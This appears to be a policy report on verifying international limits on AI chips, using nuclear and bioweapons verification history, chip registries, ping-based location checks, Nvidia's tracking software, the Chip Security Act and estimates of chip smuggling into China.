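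Iraq also tried to hide the purpose of its purchases from suppliers. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts over 200 foreign suppliers to the chemical, biological and missile programmes, many of which did not know what their goods were for. Iraq bought through front companies and middlemen, used false end-user certificates, and routed deliveries through a neighbouring country. It sometimes bought into suppliers, as in 1987, when it acquired part of H+H Metalform, a German maker of machines that form thin-walled tubes. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the firm went on to supply equipment and expertise for Iraq's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

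The 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but not all of it. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, when inspectors had been in the country for four years, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

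Governments responded with two reforms. The first tightened export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, had not met between 1978 and 1991. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that a secret programme had bought unlisted goods with civilian uses and used them to build items on the control list. The group therefore agreed a second list in 1992, with 67 categories of such goods, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

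The second reform, the Additional Protocol, is the nearest thing to supplier-side verification in any existing treaty system. A country that adopts it reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment to the IAEA every quarter, and its imports when the agency asks (Goodman and Stern, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2023). The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) requires each export report to give the item's identity, quantity and intended place of use. The IAEA can then compare the seller's report with the buyer's declaration. Countries also report every year on the scale of work at each site that makes certain equipment. VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022) says that governments designed the list of this equipment around chokepoints in nuclear fuel production.

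A version of the protocol for chips would be fairly easy to draft. South Korea would report memory exports, Taiwan would report processors, and China would declare the output of its own fabs each year. An international agency would hold the records, so Beijing might trust them more than statements from Nvidia. China's declaration would still need checking, which the protocol provides for by letting inspectors visit a wide range of sites at 24 hours' notice.

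But reports from honest sellers don't reveal what other sellers are doing. From 1996 the UN ran a similar system for Iraq, in which Iraq and its suppliers' governments both had to report sales of sensitive goods. While inspectors were out of the country, from the end of 1998 until late 2002, supplier governments kept reporting but Iraq stopped. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body, found that Iraq had imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies during this time. It concluded that export controls, reports from both sides and inspections on the ground were all necessary, and that licensing exports based on end-user certificates was not enough.

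### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took back to Pakistan centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan was buying goods that no export rule covered, but suppliers took several years to coordinate even makeshift controls.

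Khan later turned from buying to selling, and his network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya it had parts made in places where export controls were weak or officials had little reason to look, including a factory in Malaysia that produced thousands of centrifuge components. The established nuclear suppliers had made no sales to Libya, so they had none to report. Libya was under IAEA inspection at the time, and Baker lists it among the countries whose secret facilities the inspectors missed.

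Intelligence agencies had penetrated A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network. In October 2003 American and British officials, with German and Italian help, had the ship BBC China diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Washington and London, and it renounced its weapons programmes that December. The equipment and documents it gave up showed that the network had been selling a nearly complete enrichment plant and drawings for a nuclear weapon, and helped investigators trace sales to other customers.

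Khan's success suggests that controls relying on a fixed list of suppliers can be evaded, but it is a weaker precedent for making chips. A good machine shop can make centrifuge casings, but a workshop like the one in Malaysia could not make a leading AI processor, because it could not get an EUV machine or the years of experience needed to run one well. The network's methods seem more threatening further down the supply chain, where resellers and server builders handle finished chips and smugglers already use shell companies.

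### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Foreign suppliers knew almost nothing useful about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had its own microbiologists, fermenters and vaccine plants, so the programme did not depend on anything foreign companies sold, and their records could not have shown that 17 tonnes of material were missing. There were also no inspectors to follow up a suspicion, because the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for any.

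In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons facility, but for more than a decade the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

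So a closed state hid a programme this large for well over fifteen years, in a field where it did not depend on imports. This case gives sceptics of supplier-side verification a better example than the violations of the Versailles Treaty that Dodge and Hochberg cite, which other governments knew about. If China became self-sufficient in chips, tools and memory, foreign suppliers would know as little about its AI projects as they knew about Biopreparat. Other evidence would remain, such as the electricity use of a large data centre, which is far higher than that of a fermenter.

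### Iran's home-made centrifuges

Iran made a change similar to the one China is attempting with chips. It bought centrifuge designs and parts from the Khan network from the late 1980s, then learned to make the machines in its own workshops. Sales of finished centrifuges were soon a poor guide to how many Iran had.

Outsiders could still count some of the materials. Centrifuge rotors need a strong material such as high-strength aluminium, special steel or carbon fibre, and Iran bought much of this abroad. The amount of fibre bought limits how many rotors can be made, just as the number of memory stacks bought limits how many chips can be made. The 2015 nuclear deal made this limit easier to estimate by requiring Iran to make many nuclear-related purchases through a monitored channel, as Baker notes. But the limit doesn't show how many rotors Iran made or where it put them, and it stops being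 useful once a country produces the material itself or has a large stockpile.

Counting Iran's centrifuges required inspectors. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored Iran's production of rotors and bellows, the flexible joints inside some centrifuges, and kept track of the finished parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran cut the agency's access in 2021 and removed its cameras in 2022, after which the IAEA said it could no longer account for all the centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made. Supplier governments had no records that could provide the missing information.

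An advanced chip fab in China would be harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop, which can fit in an ordinary industrial building. Advanced fabs are enormous, and their locations are usually public. Outsiders would be less sure how many AI chips a fab had produced, which is why some proposals would put monitors inside. Iran's case suggests that such monitors work while the host tolerates them, and that production during any gap in monitoring is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

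### How well nuclear verification has worked

Baker studied three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each, Baker compared what the verification systems did, which violations they caught or missed, and what negotiators had argued about. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors did fail. The IAEA's older inspection agreements, for example, concentrated on declared sites, and under them Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency did not notice.

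The stronger system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which includes the Additional Protocol, is nearly untested against secret weapons work, according to Baker. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran after receiving tips about at least some of them, and Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding such sites. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities. Exporters' reports help, but they have never been enough to establish that a country has no such activities.

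Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with considerable preparation, the main difficulties in verifying rules on large AI training runs would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Engineers would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend after a failure. The argument mostly concerns chips that inspectors can reach, and is less reassuring about hidden ones, which resemble the cases that older nuclear inspections missed.

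During the negotiations, big uranium producers opposed inspections of uranium mining and ore processing, the steps they led in, and chip suppliers may be just as reluctant to accept inspections. But countries with nuclear weapons volunteered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants, which eased other countries' fears that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. The United States could make a similar offer for its data centres, which would give Beijing information about American AI projects that records of chip sales to China cannot.

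*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Its index, published by Uppsala University, combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of inspectors and provisions for satellites and other national surveillance have lower weights.

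| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its later successor) | 56.84 |
| INF (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions, the most alarming being the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had the same reason and the same ability to demand strict checks on each other. An agreement that relied on American, Taiwanese and South Korean sales records would lack that symmetry.

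The index's scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The index came out of a two-day research event, its makers chose the weights, and it measures an agreement's provisions rather than how much cheating the agreement catches. The Iran deal scored nearly 49, but one of its main parties withdrew within three years.

### The limits of a handful of cases

All of these programmes eventually became known. If a country has hidden one perfectly, that programme is missing from this list, and any detection method will look more successful than it is. Baker accepts this but thinks few secret nuclear arsenals remain unknown, partly because a country has to reveal a bomb to deter anyone with it. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for hacking or weapons research for years without announcing it, much as the Soviet Union kept its germ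 weapons secret.

These cases don't isolate the effect of supplier records. Iraq faced sanctions, surprise inspections and a high-level defection within a few years, and no comparable country had the inspections without the records in the 1990s. The cases also don't show how often false alarms occur. In 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's purchases, and it could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme (UNSCOM 1999). Together, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq claimed to have destroyed at one site. Gaps like these looked suspicious before the 2003 invasion, but searchers found no hidden arsenal afterwards.

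### Chips compared with fissile material

Most of what governments know about counting dangerous goods comes from tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can explode in a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one weapon, and some critics think those amounts are too high. Chips are easier to watch in one important way, because losing track of a few boxes is not a disaster. A covert AI project needs thousands of chips at the very least, along with a building, cooling and a large power supply.

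The short useful life of chips also helps controls. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so one undetected theft is a permanent problem. AI chips wear out or become outdated within years, much as growth medium expires, so a covert project would need fresh supplies to keep up. But legitimate buyers also keep restocking, so verifiers would have to track a large flow of new chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

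Civilian demand would make hidden chips harder to detect than Iraq's growth medium was. Iraq's purchase stood out because it was nearly 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. The missing medium was 44% of the shipment. China has an enormous legitimate demand for AI chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 2% of the 4.6 million that Harithas projected for the end of 2025, and an ordinary stocktaking error could conceal a gap that small. To find it, verifiers would need something close to a serial number and a location for every chip.

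Fissile material also leaves traces. Inspectors can swab a surface and find uranium particles long after the equipment has gone, as they did in Iran. AI chips emit no radiation, and a building that once held 100,000 of them might show little more than an oversized power connection.

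## What technical tests show about tracking chips after sale

Unlike plutonium, a modern AI chip can prove its identity to a computer thousands of kilometres away. A supplier could therefore record the location of every chip it has sold and regularly check whether each one is still there. Engineers have demonstrated parts of this, and Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use a version of it. But the people who proposed these checks mostly had smugglers in mind, and a government hiding an AI project is a much tougher opponent.

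### A registry and a random sample

A chip registry has one entry for each chip, recording who owns it and which building it is in. The maker gives every chip a unique identity, such as a serial number or a secret key stored inside it. Owners report each sale and move. Inspectors then pick entries at random and visit the buildings to check whether the chips are there.

The reports of sales and moves are a weak point, because a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however often it changes hands. This role could go to the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that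 enforces export controls.

The random sample can be small. If a share p of the chips is missing and inspectors check n entries, then:

Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a registry covered all 4.6 million AI chips that Harithas projected for China at the end of 2025, and 100,000 of them, about 2%, had gone to a hidden site. Inspectors who checked only 150 entries would have a 95% chance of finding a gap. Smaller diversions need larger samples:

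| Missing chips out of 4.6 million | Approximate share | Chance of finding a gap in 150 checks | Chance in 1,500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 3% | 26% |

One missing chip is weak evidence of cheating, though. Suppose honest owners lose track of 1% of their chips through breakage and bad paperwork. Inspectors would then have to distinguish an honest country with 1% missing from a cheating one with 3% missing, and 150 checks are too few for that. With 500 checks, they would expect to find about 5 missing chips in the honest country and 15 in the cheating one. If they raised the alarm at 10 or more, they would catch the cheating country about 93% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one about 3% of the time.

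These figures assume that inspectors draw individual chips from the whole list. They could travel less by choosing ten of 500 data centres and counting every chip inside, but if all the missing chips came from one data centre, they would have a 2% chance of choosing it. They also need to arrive with little warning, before the owner can bring in chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps.

Checking a sample of listed chips cannot reveal chips that were never listed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend first locating the chips, either through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring them continuously. For China, the hard part would be the initial count, because it has a stock of chips that are unaccounted for.

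### Timing a reply

Visiting hundreds of buildings is slow, and a government may refuse to let inspectors in. Ping-based location verification checks a chip from a distance, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code that only this chip should hold, and sends the result back.
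3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. A match shows that the reply came from something holding the private key. Because the number was new, the reply can't be a recording of an earlier one.
4. The server stops the timer and calculates how far away the chip could be at most.

The signal has to go there and back, so the formula is:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

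Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 150 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. A cautious verifier would use 150 km, in case part of the route is a radio link.

Network equipment, indirect routes and processing inside the chip also delay real replies. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. So a fast reply shows that the chip is close, but a bad connection can make a nearby chip's reply slow.

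Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that ought to be in Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds would rule out all of China. Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

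Satellite navigation would be more precise than timing a chip's replies, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also found that timing replies is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It recommended combining timing with a central chip registry.

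Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure for the precision of location verification, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. That is precise enough for an export-control officer, who mainly wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. It is much less helpful under an agreement with China, where the declared and hidden data centres would be in the same country and might be in the same industrial park. Getting close to this precision would also require landmarks on Chinese territory, and Washington would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them.

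Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip could reveal its general location without giving inspectors access to the building. A list of approximate locations is also less useful than a precise one for choosing military targets, so a government might be more willing to provide it.

Scher and Thiergart consider a chip's private key the main security problem. Anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They assume the cheater is a well-funded state with skilled engineers, and they expect that chips would need better protection to withstand such an attacker.

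A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply to pings, and the verifier can't tell whether it is broken, in storage or running in a hidden data centre. If 970,000 out of a million registered chips replied correctly, the verifier would have to assume that up to 30,000 might be in a covert project until someone went to look for them. The pings would still have narrowed the search from a million chips to 30,000.

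Location is also weak evidence of use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means something only in context, and that real-time tracking at scale is infeasible because chips sit inside devices and servers in opaque surroundings. The objection about context is strong because cloud companies rent chips to customers in other countries. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Enforcing it depends on cloud companies knowing their customers, and pings don't help with that.

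### How the methods compare

The CSET study is the most thorough comparison of these methods, judging each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's authors, listed the candidates in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*: physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and remote methods such as GPS, pings, and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

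Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings, though this result comes from a model rather than a field trial. CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious cases. It also recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that BIS can see what works before making anything compulsory.

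The IAPS study estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is more guarded, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

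CSET was studying export controls, so its results do not apply directly to an international agreement. BIS benefits from every smuggling ring it discovers, even if others continue. Verifying a cap on computing requires an upper limit on how many chips remain hidden, which the number found per dollar does not provide. Physical inspections probably do better by this standard than they did in CSET's simulations, because inspectors can account for chips that send no signal and can tell which building a chip is in.

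To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the reporting servers. China would probably insist on an international agency instead.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Engineers have already demonstrated ping-based checks on Nvidia's H100, a chip that first went on sale in 2022, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The checks would most likely use remote attestation, a security feature that lets advanced chips prove their identity cryptographically. A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the method would resist an owner who wanted to cheat.

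In 2025, Nvidia introduced its own software for monitoring large numbers of chips, called Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported at the time that customers could choose whether to use it, and that it tracked power use and temperature as well as location. The software assesses location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

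Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to join the system to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that this is a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

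Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had shipped around 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the tool covers about 1% of them. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it includes or what happens to a company that refuses.

The design suits an honest cloud company that wants to prove it has followed the rules, but a dishonest one can cheat more easily because the customer operates the tool. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. That risk matters more for an agreement between governments than for catching a reseller.

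### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would make location checks a legal requirement for exported AI chips. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require them for any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The draft allows several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
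- certificates from American-based companies that keep continuous, secure control of their chips abroad;
- ping-based verification;
- any other method that the department finds can establish location with significant confidence.

The draft would require licensed exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. It would not require companies to build location hardware into their chips.

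The most useful provision for an international agreement may be the one that lets the department keep a registry of every covered chip, with its location and current user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version of the act a House committee passed in March 2026 still leaves the registry optional, and argues that it should be compulsory because the data could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument is sound. The IAEA learned with Iran's centrifuges that it is very hard to reconstruct what happened during a gap in the records.

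Rehman also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits without saying they should be random or at short notice, so a cheat would have time to move things. The deadlines are also long, since basic checks could come a year after the bill becomes law and improved ones about four years after.

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have said that it would force companies to put kill switches in their chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids them. The July 2025 draft says only that nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch, which does not amount to a ban. The difference could matter abroad, since China has already complained about possible backdoors in American chips.

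The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with one bill restricting chip sales to China and another pressing allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools, according to an article reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

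Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The bill's prospects therefore looked good in early December, but it was not yet law.

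The chip industry's main technical objection came in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

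Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia did not confirm his account, and he said the company never put this in writing. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make its own location tool compulsory for a class of customers. It is hard to see how basic tracking could be infeasible if Nvidia plans to require it. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, at least of how well tracking would work against a state. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, which the system would check before the chip could connect.

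### Chips already in use

Physical inspection works on any chip, however old, and could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The obstacle is political, since the host has to let the inspectors in.

IAPS thought companies could add location pings to chips through software alone, while Scher and Thiergart say on-chip location checks would need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. Much of this disagreement arises because they have different opponents in mind. Software may be enough to expose a reseller who diverts a few servers, but Scher and Thiergart want something that a government's engineers can't defeat.

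Even the software version doesn't work on every chip. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on is available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China, are all older. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could support some of these older chips, but their owners would still have to install the software and keep the chips connected.

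| Check | Does it work on chips already sold? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and random inspections | Yes | Access to the buildings |
| Pings using software | On some models | A cooperative owner, a connection and a nearby landmark |
| Pings or other checks using an added secure processor | Possibly, after more development | Physical access to every chip |
| Stronger protection for the key inside the chip | No | New chips |

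One design puts an added processor and the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Besides reporting a location, the device could, for example, record the contents of the chip's memory so that inspectors can compare them with the work the owner declared. But inspectors can fit devices only to chips that are presented to them. A government that had already hidden 100,000 chips would leave them out of the programme, so these devices would do little to reduce the number of unaccounted chips.

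### Chips from makers that do not cooperate

The maker of a chip assigns the chip's identity, installs its private key and writes the software that signs its replies. The United States has good reason to trust the result when Nvidia does this. Huawei would do it for the Ascend chips, and the Chinese government could order Huawei to leave some chips off the registry or hand over their keys. An agreement could require Huawei to take part, but the United States would then need inspectors in Chinese fabs to confirm that the company had registered every chip it made. Supplier-side verification was supposed to reduce the need for such access to Chinese territory.

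In the accounting identity for hidden chips, location tracking can therefore reduce undetected imports (I) and make it harder to move declared chips to hidden sites, but it does not reduce undeclared domestic output (D). The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act covers a related problem, in which foreign firms produce enough AI chips to undermine the act's goals. The Commerce Department could first try to extend American export rules to those chips and, if that failed, waive the tracking requirements.

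## What smuggling data show about how well suppliers track chips now

American export controls give Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips a legal reason to know who their customers are, and give smugglers a strong financial reason to mislead those firms. The controls are therefore the closest thing to a real-world test of verification by suppliers.

Suppliers have tracked chips poorly so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. That much capacity would be enough for six hidden clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

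### Counting chips that nobody reported

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting chips resold to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases (Supermicro and Megaspeed) account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

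A simplified version of the calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from:

Diverted chips ≈ alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Using the midpoints of both ranges and its general assumption that reporting is about 80% accurate gives about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by its median detection rate of about 25% gives a total of around 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and 190,000 at 80%. These figures are close to the ends of Epoch AI's range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

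There is little direct evidence for that rate. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

The resale count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gave the diversion count more weight in its combined estimate because indictments include specific quantities.

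Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and researchers can count them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. A government that wanted chips for a covert project would not need to advertise, and it could order the dealers to stop. That would remove most of the evidence the resale method relies on.

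### Why the estimates differ

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, a smuggler sets up a real cloud company outside China, buys chips in bulk directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-exports some of the chips.

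*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025.

| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's 90% range for both years is 194,000 to 1.3 million, which overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's. Much of the gap between their estimates comes from different assumptions about which chip models the smugglers chose. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed, and one Blackwell chip, the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000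 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they share sources. ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure, Epoch AI's resale model also draws on CNAS, and all three rely on many of the same press reports. A single case can also change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

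### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server builder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. The servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, and brokers then sent most of them on to China.

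According to the indictment, this company could not have stored or used so many servers. If so, a seller who had checked the company's floor space and power supply should have become suspicious.

The group allegedly planned for inspections as well. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposed to be in storage but had already gone to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports allegations that Sun helped stage dummy servers for the visit and lied to the officer. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies. A chip registry would fail in the same way if inspectors relied on stickers rather than electronic identity checks.

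The American authorities eventually traced the servers. Epoch AI notes that BIS, the American export-control agency, had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment became public. Epoch AI adds that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That would help someone estimate how many chips a country has, even if the chips can't be recovered.

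On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang had not appeared in court by October. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

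The amount that reached China is also uncertain. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, although other passages imply that more than half of the total went there.

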